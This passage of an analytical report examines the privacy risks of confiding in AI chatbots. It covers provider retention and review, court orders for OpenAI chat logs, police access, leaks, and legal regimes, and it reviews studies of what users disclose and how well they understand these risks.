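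Other companies also routinely handle conversations. OpenAI passes personal data to vendors that provide services such as hosting, customer support and safety checks, and requires them to follow its instructions. It may also pass the data to a company that buys OpenAI, which is one of the cases that worried Nissenbaum. All five services in Christakis's comparison promise in some form not to sell users' data. A service can keep that promise and still share data with many vendors, and users usually can't tell which vendors see readable text.

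### Paid, business, temporary and local versions

Paying for ChatGPT Plus or Pro removes the ads. It does not change the default on training, and staff may still read conversations. (OpenAI also has a free version without ads, which allows fewer messages.)

Companies typically don't train on their business customers' data, as King and colleagues note, but the administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read what its users type. If the bus driver used an account that her employer provided, she would reduce the small risk from training but greatly increase the risk she cares about most. OpenAI may also tell her employer that she has a personal account if she registers it with her work email address.

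Temporary chats in ChatGPT do not appear in the history, create memories, show ads or contribute to training, and OpenAI deletes them within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep them. Until then, OpenAI stores them on its servers like any other chat. Their main advantage is that there is less time for something to go wrong. If a breach is equally likely every day, a copy kept for 30 days is about one sixtieth as exposed as one kept for five years.

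Meta has gone further with Incognito Chat, which it announced for WhatsApp and its own AI app on 13 May 2026. The aim is that Meta itself cannot read the conversation. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

1. The user's phone asks Meta's server for cryptographic proof of the software it is running. If this doesn't match the version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing.
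2. The phone encrypts the message and sends it through a relay belonging to another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who is writing but not what, while Meta receives the encrypted message without learning who sent it.
3. An isolated part of the server's hardware decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It then erases both from its memory.

The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the underlying system, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed the severe ones before launch. A second firm, NCC Group, tested the same technology in an earlier feature that summarises messages, and warned that the user's anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not colluding. Researchers have also found ways to break into similar hardware, so reading these chats is very difficult but not impossible. Christakis had proposed a similar design, called Sealed Mode, two months before the announcement.

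Someone who runs a model on her own computer does not need a provider, so nobody else stores the conversation, reviews it or trains on it. A person with access to the computer could still find it. Such models are usually less capable than hosted ones, and running one takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. DeepSeek publishes models that can be run this way, so people can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China.

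### When courts want the conversations

A court can override a provider's rules on deletion. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the magistrate judge in the case, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. While such an order is in force, deleting a conversation may remove it from the user's screen but not from the provider's records.

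Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised consumer logs, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, as Anderson Kill explains in *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025). OpenAI offered to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang refused, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld her orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

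Most of the 108 million conversations come from people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the order covers at most about one in a hundred. The logs don't include users' names, although some of the stories in them may be recognisable.

The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Whether or not the accusation is true, companies that expect to be sued may decide that deleting users' conversations is legally riskier than keeping them.

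A user's own legal disputes are more likely to expose conversations under her name. The other side can ask for them in a divorce or an employment case, as Christakis points out in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). If the bus driver kept working and had a crash, lawyers for the injured children could seek her chats, and the message about blackouts would be evidence that she knew of the danger. A message that was harmless when she sent it could do her serious harm because of something that happened later.

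Conversations between a lawyer and a client are privileged, meaning that the other side generally cannot obtain them. US courts have so far been unwilling to treat conversations with a chatbot the same way. *Think Before You Chat* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the leading case, Heppner, in which a criminal defendant had asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that about 31 documents recording these exchanges were not privileged.

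Rakoff also rejected a narrower protection for "work product", which is material prepared for a lawsuit. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, a Stanford Law Review article, argues that this was a mistake because the federal rules protect what the parties prepare themselves as well as what their lawyers prepare. Another ruling, Warner, conflicts with Heppner on this point, and Christakis considers the question unsettled. Even if the article is right, the protection would cover only preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not help someone who had asked about her blackouts months before any dispute.

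### Police and intelligence agencies

Providers sometimes contact the police on their own initiative, and sometimes face criticism for not doing so. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged the conversations of a person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company banned the account without telling the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. In Strasbourg, a provider referred a conversation, which led to an armed police call-out.

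The bus driver's message might raise the same question, since she is describing a danger to children. OpenAI's policy allows it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would do so here. Christakis notes that the criteria for referrals, their number and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

Police can also compel disclosure with subpoenas, court orders and warrants. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that the Constitution requires a warrant for chat logs because users reasonably expect them to be private. A warrant normally concerns a known suspect, but police can use a reverse warrant to make a company identify everyone who typed particular words. Those people could include a novelist, a worried parent or a student as well as the criminal.

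OpenAI has received a first "reverse prompt warrant", according to the listing for IAPP's conference session *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs*. This may be the warrant that Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, judged much narrower than its name implies. Investigators already had evidence linking one ChatGPT user to websites with child sexual abuse material. They knew a specific prompt the user had entered and the two long replies, so the request was unlikely to identify anyone else.

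Non-Americans outside the US have another reason for concern about American providers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain their communications from US companies without a warrant for each target.

### Leaks and shared links

Some conversations become public without any legal demand. In August 2025, people found ChatGPT conversations in search results. The users had created links to share them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, though some evidently did not understand what the box did. King and colleagues report that OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash, and that Amazon also lets search engines index chats that users of its Nova chatbot share, though without the user's name.

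Something similar may have happened on a larger scale at xAI. When Christakis asked Grok about the risk of leaks, its answer mentioned about 370,000 transcripts that search engines had indexed. He warns that chatbots are unreliable sources on their own data practices, so the number needs confirmation from another source. Users can avoid this exposure by never creating a link.

She has much less control over breaches. Part 2 of Christakis's study lists databases left open to the internet, stolen login details and tracking software that passed on information. Chatbots that can read a user's email and files give attackers more ways in. A breach can expose only what the company has kept.

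### What the law gives users and allows governments

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's rights | No general federal privacy law. California and 19 other states have their own. California's lets people see, correct and delete their data and limit the use of sensitive data. | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see, correct, delete and move their data and object to some uses. EU law also bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data. | The Personal Information Protection Law (2021) lets people see, correct and delete their data. Companies need separate consent for sensitive data. |
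| State's powers | Subpoenas, court orders and warrants, plus Section 702 for foreigners abroad. | Police and courts can demand data under each member state's law. | Companies must assist police and security agencies, usually without a judge's prior approval. The National Intelligence Law (2017) requires organisations to support intelligence work. |

A user's rights depend mostly on where she lives, but a government's power to get her data also depends on where the company and its servers are. Someone in France who uses ChatGPT has European rights against OpenAI, but OpenAI must still obey American courts. OpenAI promises to apply its policy's protections wherever it processes data, but the policy allows disclosure when the law requires it.

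European law changes how AI companies treat users. OpenAI needs European users' consent to personalise ads. Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting disables personalisation outside the European Economic Area and the UK, but not within them. Legal rights protect users less when regulators struggle to reach the company. When DeepSeek launched in Europe in early 2025, Italy's regulator banned it within 72 hours and authorities in more than thirteen European jurisdictions opened investigations. Neither the ban nor the investigations do much to help users get back what they have already typed.

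### Harms on record and harms that remain possible

Several kinds of exposure have certainly happened. Heppner's chats lost the protection he had claimed for them, strangers could find shared ChatGPT conversations through search engines, and police have acted on information from providers. A court also ordered OpenAI to give the 108 million logs to opposing lawyers, but that does not show that any user was harmed as a result.

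Other harms are plausible but have few or no publicly documented cases. A model might repeat a private conversation to a stranger, an insurer might buy inferences drawn from chats, or police might routinely ask who typed a certain phrase. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these harms are rare, because someone who loses a job after a leak, for example, may never learn what her employer saw.

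The probabilities in the earlier formula therefore remain mostly unknown. There are no public figures on, for example, what share of conversations staff read or how often a referral to the police is a mistake. OpenAI publishes counts of government requests, but these don't measure harm, partly because some of the requests concern dangerous criminals.

### Where services really differ

Even without those probabilities, a few features are enough to tell which of two otherwise similar services is riskier.

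- Whether the provider can read the conversation. This is probably the biggest difference. A model on the user's own computer exposes nothing to a provider, and Meta's Incognito Chat very little, whereas an ordinary chatbot exposes everything.
- How long a readable copy exists. With "Keep Activity" off, Gemini stores chats for up to 72 hours. Other copies last for 30 days or several years, and some developers keep chats indefinitely.
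- How easily someone can connect the text to a person. A chat under a real name is riskier than one from a user who hasn't logged in, although the IP address may still identify her.
- Who can look without needing anyone's permission, such as an employer who administers the account or the provider's reviewers.
- What else the company does with the text, including training and advertising.
- Which governments can demand it, and what the user can do about misuse.

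Some differences between chatbots and between plans sound important but barely change the risk. Claude and ChatGPT with training off both delete a conversation within about 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions for safety and the law, so a person who tells them both the same things is not ignoring a large difference in risk. Neither is someone who types the same things into ChatGPT Plus as into the free plan, because the only privacy difference is that Plus has no ads. An experiment would therefore test calibration much more fairly by comparing a locally run model with an ordinary chatbot than by comparing two well-known brands.

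How much each feature matters also depends on whom the user has reason to fear. The bus driver has more reason to worry about an account her employer can read than about a server in China, because the Chinese state has little use for information about her blackouts. A Chinese dissident living abroad has more reason to worry about the server.

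## What do people tell chatbots?

How much a leak or a court order can hurt someone depends on what they typed. Chatbot companies have records of what people type, but outside researchers mostly rely on conversations that people made public, donated to a study or typed into a free research chatbot. Their estimates of the share of conversations that contain personal details range from 8% to more than 70%, largely because they counted different things and studied different people.

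### Conversations with public links

The 8% comes from Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025 they collected conversations that users had shared through public links and that search engines or web archives had picked up. They analysed 100,342 of them: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot.

The researchers kept only the user's side of each conversation. Software first substituted placeholders for details that have a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A language model then looked for private details that depend on context, such as an employer or a medical condition, ignoring public figures and other public information. It found 9,623 private details in 8,131 conversations, or 8% of all the conversations.

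Locations were the most common type of personal detail (3,485), followed by profile details such as names, jobs and family members (2,217), identity and account numbers (1,030) and contact details (829). Financial details (447), health details (327) and passwords or other login credentials (250) were less common. Mollaeefar and colleagues rated 76% of all the details as low risk and 23% as high or critical.

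Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations, and the model's labels matched theirs in 77.5% of cases. The model flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, partly because it included mentions of cities that didn't identify anyone. It labeled profile details about 60% as often as the experts did. Correcting for both errors would probably make profile details the most common type.

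The errors matter even more for the 8% figure. The model labeled 117 of the 200 conversations as having no private details, but the experts found some in 31 of those. If the model missed private details at the same rate throughout the collection, about 31% of all the conversations would contain them. That estimate is unreliable because the sample of 117 is small and perhaps has too many hard cases. Still, 8% is probably much too low, even for conversations that people were willing to share.

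### Complete chat histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their chat histories under the GDPR and donate them, so the study didn't rely on what people choose to share publicly. The donations contained 138,000 conversations going back to December 2022. A language model found personal data, a broad legal category that covers anything from a first name to a political opinion, in 35% of the conversations. Its labels matched human reviewers' labels 79% of the time. Locations, health, and information about family and friends came up most often.

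Disclosure also became more common and more varied over time. Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign of growing trust in ChatGPT, but people also changed what they used it for. The share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the share about programming was about half as large. Someone who switches from asking about code to asking about a rash will reveal more, even if they are just as careful.

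Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, had a language model rate the health privacy risk of 179,057 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The conversations were donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. Two thirds of these got a 2, which covers things like exercise habits or an age mentioned for context. Only 3.6% of all conversations got a 4 or a 5, the ratings for named clinics, stigmatised conditions such as HIV or addiction, and patient numbers.

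The 21% could be too high or too low. Zaman and Hoque instructed the model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it probably counted some questions that people asked out of curiosity or for a relative. But software had removed names and places before the model saw the text, which would have hidden some of the most identifying details. Zaman and Hoque report 94% accuracy, but their reviewers judged labels that the model had already assigned and justified, which makes it easier to agree.

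They also examined 7,051 facts that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about 766 of these users. Only 4.6% followed a message in which the user asked it to remember something. ChatGPT saved the rest unasked, so a user who mentioned an illness in passing could end up with it in a lasting profile. (OpenAI has since replaced the visible list of saved facts with a summary by default.)

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the facts saved in memory contained health information. However, they gave 82% of all the saved facts the lowest risk rating, which they reserve for text without any personal health information, so by that rating only 18% contained any. They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details, but the share rated 4 or 5 was 3.6% in both the memories and the conversations.

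### Pasted text

People also reveal a lot in passing, through text they paste in. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis, found many cases in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial tool for detecting personally identifiable information on a sample of 5,000 English conversations, and it flagged more than 70% of them.

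This overstates how much people revealed about themselves. Most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users were asking for stories, so some of the people were fictional. The tool also wrongly flagged bits of computer code as web addresses. But it wasn't designed to detect sensitive topics such as drug use or sexual preferences, which appeared in almost 15% of conversations.

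How often the tool found PII varied by task, from 48% of translation requests to 16% of requests to edit code. One user pasted in code with a programmer's full name and work email address at the top. Another pasted a business message that named a contact and the price he had agreed to. Disclosures like these can put someone at risk who has never used the chatbot. The MIT students who gave away their friends' contact details for pizza also put other people at risk.

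### Does caution fade during a chat?

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may become less aware of privacy as a conversation goes on. Their evidence comes from the 2,036 longest conversations, which the model had to read in sections. In 407 of these, it found 1,182 private details, most of them near the end of the conversation.

| Part of the user's messages | Private details | Share |
|---|---|---|
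| First quarter | 149 | 12.6% |
| Second quarter | 143 | 12.1% |
| Third quarter | 181 | 15.3% |
| Last quarter | 709 | 60.0% |

Disclosure stayed nearly flat for the first three quarters of the conversation and then almost quadrupled, whereas it should have risen throughout if caution faded gradually. The last quarter contained 54% of the high-risk details and 65% of the low-risk ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people were slowly opening up.

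Part of the jump may come from how Mollaeefar and colleagues measured position. They divided each message's number by the total number of messages in the conversation, so everything in a single-message conversation counts as the last quarter. These conversations can easily be among the longest, because one pasted report can run to 20,000 characters. If 47% of the details came from single-message conversations and the rest were spread evenly, the last quarter would contain 60% of them and each of the others about 13%, which is very close to the figures in the table. The true share from single messages may be far lower, but other short conversations have a milder version of the same problem, since the last quarter of a five-message conversation contains two messages.

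Measuring position by message also ignores message length. Someone might send ten short questions about tenancy law and then paste in the whole lease, with names, addresses and bank details. The private details would all come at the end because most of the text did.

Changing tasks could have the same effect. A user who asks what makes a good cover letter has no reason to name an employer, but has to name one when asking the chatbot to write the letter. Mollaeefar and colleagues accept that the structure of the task could explain their results equally well. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, point out that the topic, length, order and intimacy of disclosures tend to change together in natural conversations, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. A fairer test would compare the same kind of request early and late in a conversation.

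Mollaeefar and colleagues also found private details in 20% of the longest conversations, about two and a half times the overall rate. That increase is small for the difference in length. The median user typed 335 characters in total, so a conversation of 20,000 characters is about 60 times as long. The model also flagged a long conversation if it detected something in any section, so longer conversations had more chances of a false alarm.

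So the 60% figure is little evidence that people become careless. It may still help designers, since a warning shown only at the start of a conversation would appear long before users share many of the details, regardless of why they share them later.

### What a conversation gives away indirectly

Counting explicit details misses what someone could infer from the rest of a conversation. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tried to measure this with 240 simulated conversations. They took profiles of people from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat with GPT-5.4, telling Claude to treat personal information as private by default. They then gave GPT-5.4 each finished conversation without the profile and asked it to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and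 history of counselling.

Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, and allowing three guesses per fact raised this to 41%. It correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. The mental-health figures are less impressive than they look, because they allow three guesses and one of the six facts, the person's level of distress, has only three possible values. A conversation about feeling low is also likely to reveal something about the speaker's mental health.

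A model played the users, so the study cannot show how much real people disclose. Wang and colleagues compared the conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found about nine inferable facts in each, but not the same ones. GPT-5.4 could infer a mental-health condition in 98% of the simulated conversations and an age in 47%, compared with 58% and 88% of the real sessions. Real people seem to reveal more about their lives in general than the simulated users did, and less about their diagnoses.

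In the transcripts, counselling clients disclosed more in longer sessions, but session length accounted for only about 6% of the variation in disclosure. The link might be stronger among people who start by asking a chatbot for something impersonal, such as a recipe, because counselling clients already come to talk about themselves.

The simulation shows that a lot can still be inferred from cautious conversation. For example, a user who withholds her age and job may mention a teenage son, a night shift and a ward, which hint at both. She would probably believe she had lowered her risk more than she had.

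### Secrets told to chatbots

Researchers need surveys to find out whether users have told anyone else what they tell chatbots, because chat logs don't show this. According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), 32% of AI users have confided something to a chatbot after keeping it from a parent, a close friend, a colleague or a health professional. The figure was 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts, 43% among users with children at home and 25% among those without.

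DuckDuckGo promotes its competing chatbot service, Duck.ai, as more private, so it benefits if people believe that users are confiding in the wrong companies. The wording of the question probably also raised the number, since someone who asked a chatbot about haemorrhoids but didn't mention them to a colleague would seem to count. PPC Land noticed that DuckDuckGo's summary describes the parents' answers as things they had never shared with another person, which is a much stronger claim. The survey covered 1,944 US adults from an online panel in June 2026. DuckDuckGo set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the results.

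Polls by organisations without a chatbot to promote confirm that many people tell AI things they don't tell other people, but their estimates of how many differ widely. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 39% of those who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people. These users are 27% of US adults, so that is about one adult in ten. In Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people ...*, a poll of 353 Americans in September 2025, 32% had done so in the previous 30 days alone. This figure is about three times as high, perhaps because things people haven't told their family or friends include matters too recent or too dull to mention.

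Confiding only in a chatbot can also be a reasonable response to the actual risks. A man who tells a chatbot about his drinking but says nothing at work may have judged correctly that gossip is a bigger threat to him than a data breach.

### How selection skews the figures

People who create a public link have usually decided that others may read the conversation, so shared conversations should understate what people say in private. The effect could be large for health information. About 7% of the donated conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied were rated 3 or higher, meaning they mentioned at least something like an active symptom. Mollaeefar and colleagues found health details in roughly 0.3% of shared conversations. The two studies covered different countries and defined health information differently, but this probably doesn't explain a twentyfold gap. People either avoid publishing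 their health conversations, which would suggest some caution, or have less reason to share them.

Donated histories are useful because people wrote them for their own purposes, mostly before they had heard of the study. Those with the most embarrassing histories are presumably the most likely to refuse, which lowers the figures. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and these heavy users probably confide more than occasional users do. The 35% figure therefore describes heavy users better than users in general.

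WildChat's users knew in advance that researchers would collect their conversations, so they had reason to say less about themselves. The service also required no account. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing, such as generating erotic stories or getting around a model's safety rules. WildChat therefore probably contains too many sensitive requests and too few personal facts.

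Surveys can reach people who would never donate their chats, but they miss what people disclose without noticing. The user who pasted in a programmer's email address might honestly say that he has never shared personal data. In a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, chatbot users said they rarely disclose identifiers, but names and contact details are common among the private information in shared conversations.

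### What the amounts can show about calibration

These counts don't include what the user got in return. In one conversation from the shared links, a 50-year-old man who takes medication for high cholesterol and high blood pressure asks what could be causing his heartburn, nausea and shoulder pain. Mollaeefar and colleagues rated this disclosure critical, the highest level of risk. But the chatbot listed a heart attack as a possible cause, and almost nobody could be identified from those details. Comparing the benefit with the expected harm, typing them was very likely a good decision. Creating a public link was a separate decision that added risk without improving the answer.

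A small amount of disclosure is just as hard to interpret. Most conversations in the donated histories contain no health information, but that could be because users held back or because they were mostly asking about other things, such as homework. Logs also don't record what people considered typing but left out. If the bus driver asks about her blackouts without mentioning her job, her message looks the same as one from someone whose job isn't at risk.

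Testing whether people disclose less when the risk is higher requires similar users bringing similar requests to services with different risks. Among conversations shared by link, private details appeared in 7% of those from ChatGPT, 10% from Gemini and 37% from Copilot. The users, their tasks and their reasons for sharing may have differed between services, and the data don't rank the services by risk, so these figures don't show that people trust Copilot more or ignore some danger in using it.

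Donated histories are more promising for testing whether users respond to changes in risk, because every message has a date. Researchers could check whether people disclosed less after May 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. Karnam and colleagues related their trends to the release of GPT-4o, not to the court order. If disclosure didn't change after the order, the result would be ambiguous, since many users may never have heard of the order.

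Logs are most useful for finding details that the answer didn't need. A chatbot can find the bug in a program without the real password, so the 250 login credentials in the shared conversations are probably the clearest cases of oversharing. Checking a long file before every paste takes time, and a hurried programmer might reasonably accept a tiny risk instead, but this is much harder to justify when the file contains a working password to a bank account or a company's servers. Credentials appear in at most about one in 400 of the shared conversations, or somewhat more if the model missed many. Most of the other details could have improved the answer, and whether they were worth sharing depends on benefits and risks that the logs don't record.

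## Do users know the risks?

Users cannot see how risky a disclosure is, so they must rely on what they believe about a provider's data practices. These beliefs don't need to be exact. Someone who wrongly thinks that every company keeps chats for at least a decade can still share less with the one that keeps them longer, if she knows which one that is. But a user who has no idea how services differ can match her disclosure to the risk only by luck.

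Many users don't feel well informed. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 US chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 2.3 for feeling well informed about chatbots' privacy measures, 2.4 for reviewing privacy policies and 2.0 for confidence that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly. The survey didn't test whether participants' beliefs about chatbots' privacy and security were true.

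In Ive and colleagues' study, 95% of participants said they knew of at least one of three listed privacy risks, and 71% said they knew of at least two. In an open question, 93% gave at least one reason why telling a chatbot things could be risky. These results don't support the abstract's claim that 76% of participants lacked an understanding of the basics of privacy risks. The only result that adds up to 76% is the share who took at most one step to protect themselves when using chatbots, which describes their behaviour. The sample was also small, with 41 people, mostly from university computer science. Only two participants mentioned that some chatbot providers might be more trustworthy than others, which is more relevant to calibration, although nobody asked them about this directly.

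### Deletion and training

The best test of specific beliefs is the survey in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025). Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues showed a mock-up of a settings screen to 211 UK residents who used a chatbot at least once a month, and asked them what each option would do.

Most participants expected deletion to work faster than it does. 76% thought deleting their chat history would erase it permanently at once, and another 12% thought it would take a few days. Providers typically take up to 30 days. For most people, underestimating exposure by up to a month is a small error. Longer exceptions matter more, such as Google keeping reviewed chats for up to three years. Only 5% of participants thought their history might never be permanently deleted.

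Participants were more mistaken about how deletion affects a model that has already learned from their chats. Companies have no reliable way to remove the patterns it learned, but 53% of participants expected them to disappear eventually, and 32% expected them to disappear immediately.

Respondents showed the same confusion about the training opt-out. Of them, 54% correctly said that opting out stops future training but doesn't remove what the model has already learned, 36% thought it would remove that too, and 10% thought it would do nothing. The 36% have the more dangerous belief, because someone who thinks opting out works retroactively has no reason to do it before typing something sensitive.

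Many people don't know that companies can use their data to improve models, or that they can opt out. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least weekly, drawn from a broadly representative sample of UK adults. Of these, 54% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10% believed that companies didn't do so. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. Malki and colleagues found more awareness, with 76% having heard of training on chats and 29% knowing about the opt-out. The difference is probably partly due to the questions, since Malki and colleagues explained model training at the start of their survey. They also suspect that many participants understood "training" loosely, as using data to improve an app.

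Malki and colleagues then described ten things that could happen to a conversation. The table shows five of them.

| Scenario | Had considered it before | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains models on chats | 76% | 99% | 9% |
| The company's staff read chats | 40% | 91% | 25% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 46% | 93% | 29% |
| Another user gets the chatbot to reveal private chats | 27% | 68% | 42% |
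| Hackers leak chats, names and email addresses | 52% | 94% | 63% |

Few participants worried about training, and they were probably right, since a stranger is unlikely to extract one person's private message from a model. More participants worried about another user extracting their messages this way than about staff reading their chats, although such extraction has rarely happened and the major providers all reserve the right to have staff read chats. This order of concerns may still make sense, because a stranger could do more harm than a reviewer. But the participants' answers also suggest that many of them didn't connect training with the leak it could cause.

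The gap between the first two columns is just as important. Most participants had never thought about staff reading their chats, but nearly all accepted that it was possible as soon as someone asked. These people don't have the risk in mind when they type, but they hold no false belief about it that a company could correct.

### Confidentiality

Some users have false beliefs about the law. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants mistakenly believed that rules such as HIPAA, which protect what they would tell a licensed therapist, also protected what they told a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues think that participants confused the chatbot's apparent empathy with accountability. A chatbot can sound as caring as a therapist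 without anyone having a duty of confidentiality or a licence that could be revoked.

Participants also thought emotional disclosures needed less protection than financial details or their location. This underestimates how harmful exposure would be, possibly by a lot. A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, but a parent in a custody dispute cannot take back an account of suicidal thoughts once the other side has it.

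Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs are. In the UK survey, 93% accepted that the authorities could use someone's chats as evidence, so few people seem to think chats are legally off limits to the authorities. But someone could accept this and still assume that medical privacy rules apply to the company in everyday use.

### Memory

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes two mistaken folk theories about memory: that a chatbot remembers everything about its user, and that it remembers nothing. He traces both to a failure to distinguish three places where information can be. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. The context holds the current conversation and is cleared when the user closes it. Separate storage, such as saved notes and logs, remains after the conversation is closed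 and can last for years.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found two misunderstandings about chatbot memory among 18 Chinese users, mostly in their early twenties. Some thought that memory lasted for only one conversation, which could lead them to share too freely. Others thought that whatever the chatbot remembered went into its training data, and one of them had worried about this from the start. Several said they didn't know how memory worked, and one AI researcher had never used it.

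Whether users are right about a chatbot's memory can also depend on the product and the date. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, a 2025 analysis of chat logs, describes users who expected a model to recall earlier sessions when it couldn't. One asked for an instruction he had given it earlier, and the model replied that it kept nothing between interactions. Many chatbots now keep information between sessions, so a user with the same expectation today might be right.

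Users who read the documentation may still misjudge what ChatGPT remembers about them. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details to its memory unless the user asks. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request, yet 35% of users had health information in their memories. About half of all entries contained psychological information, such as a note about someone's fear of failure in career decisions. A language model labelled the entries and agreed with human reviewers on personal data only 74% of the time, so the 35% is approximate, but it is still far too high for users to rely on the documented rule.

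### What a model can infer

Users who know how long a company stores their messages can still misjudge what those messages reveal. A model can often guess someone's job or home town from remarks that mention neither. Yet one of Malki and colleagues' participants believed that chatbots couldn't threaten people's privacy as long as people kept anything personal to themselves.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can anticipate such guesses. They took 32 short, artificially generated online comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one attribute of the writer: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation or relationship status. After a practice round, each of 240 US adults worked through four comments in three steps:

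1. They rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely.
2. They learned which attribute the model could infer, and said how concerned they would be about including the comment in a chatbot conversation.
3. They rewrote the comment to prevent the inference while keeping its meaning.

On average, participants rated the correct attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Participants did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). Only 8% spotted the correct attribute in all four comments, and 14% missed it in all four, about the same share as random answers would produce.

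Participants did slightly better than this suggests, because they could often tell what a comment did not reveal. Wang and colleagues calculated a score that gives equal weight to spotting the correct attribute and ruling out the other seven. The average of 0.58 implies that participants correctly ruled out about 68% of the wrong attributes, so they rated at most 32% of them as likely, compared with 48% of the correct ones. People therefore have some sense of what a model can infer, but they miss about half of it and often suspect inferences that the comment doesn't support.

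Missing clues to occupation matters in a case like the bus driver's, because she might leave her job out of her message but mention early starts, a depot and noisy children. Using chatbots more often doesn't seem to teach people to notice such clues, since participants' scores were unrelated to how often they used chatbots. Age, gender and education made no clear difference to scores either.

Participants now knew which attribute to hide, but only 28% of their rewrites hid it. In one comment, the writer mentioned getting more respect for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which still suggested the job. Another participant replaced a mention of an MBA with "my degree", and the model could no longer infer which degree it was.

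ChatGPT, given the same information as the participants, succeeded with 50% of the comments. However, a user who asks ChatGPT to disguise a message has to send it the original, so this could protect her from someone who later reads the message elsewhere, but not from OpenAI. A model on her own computer would avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried Rescriber, a tool that removes explicit personal details. Among the comments where it found something to remove, it succeeded in 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and in 12% when it used more general wording.

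To see why rewrites failed, the researchers examined 124 of them, choosing roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. Participants most often paraphrased, which worked 37% of the time. Leaving out a detail worked 63% of the time, making it more general 67%, and making it ambiguous 71%. Sampling this way inflates all of these rates, but the comparison makes sense, because new wording doesn't help if the clue is still there.

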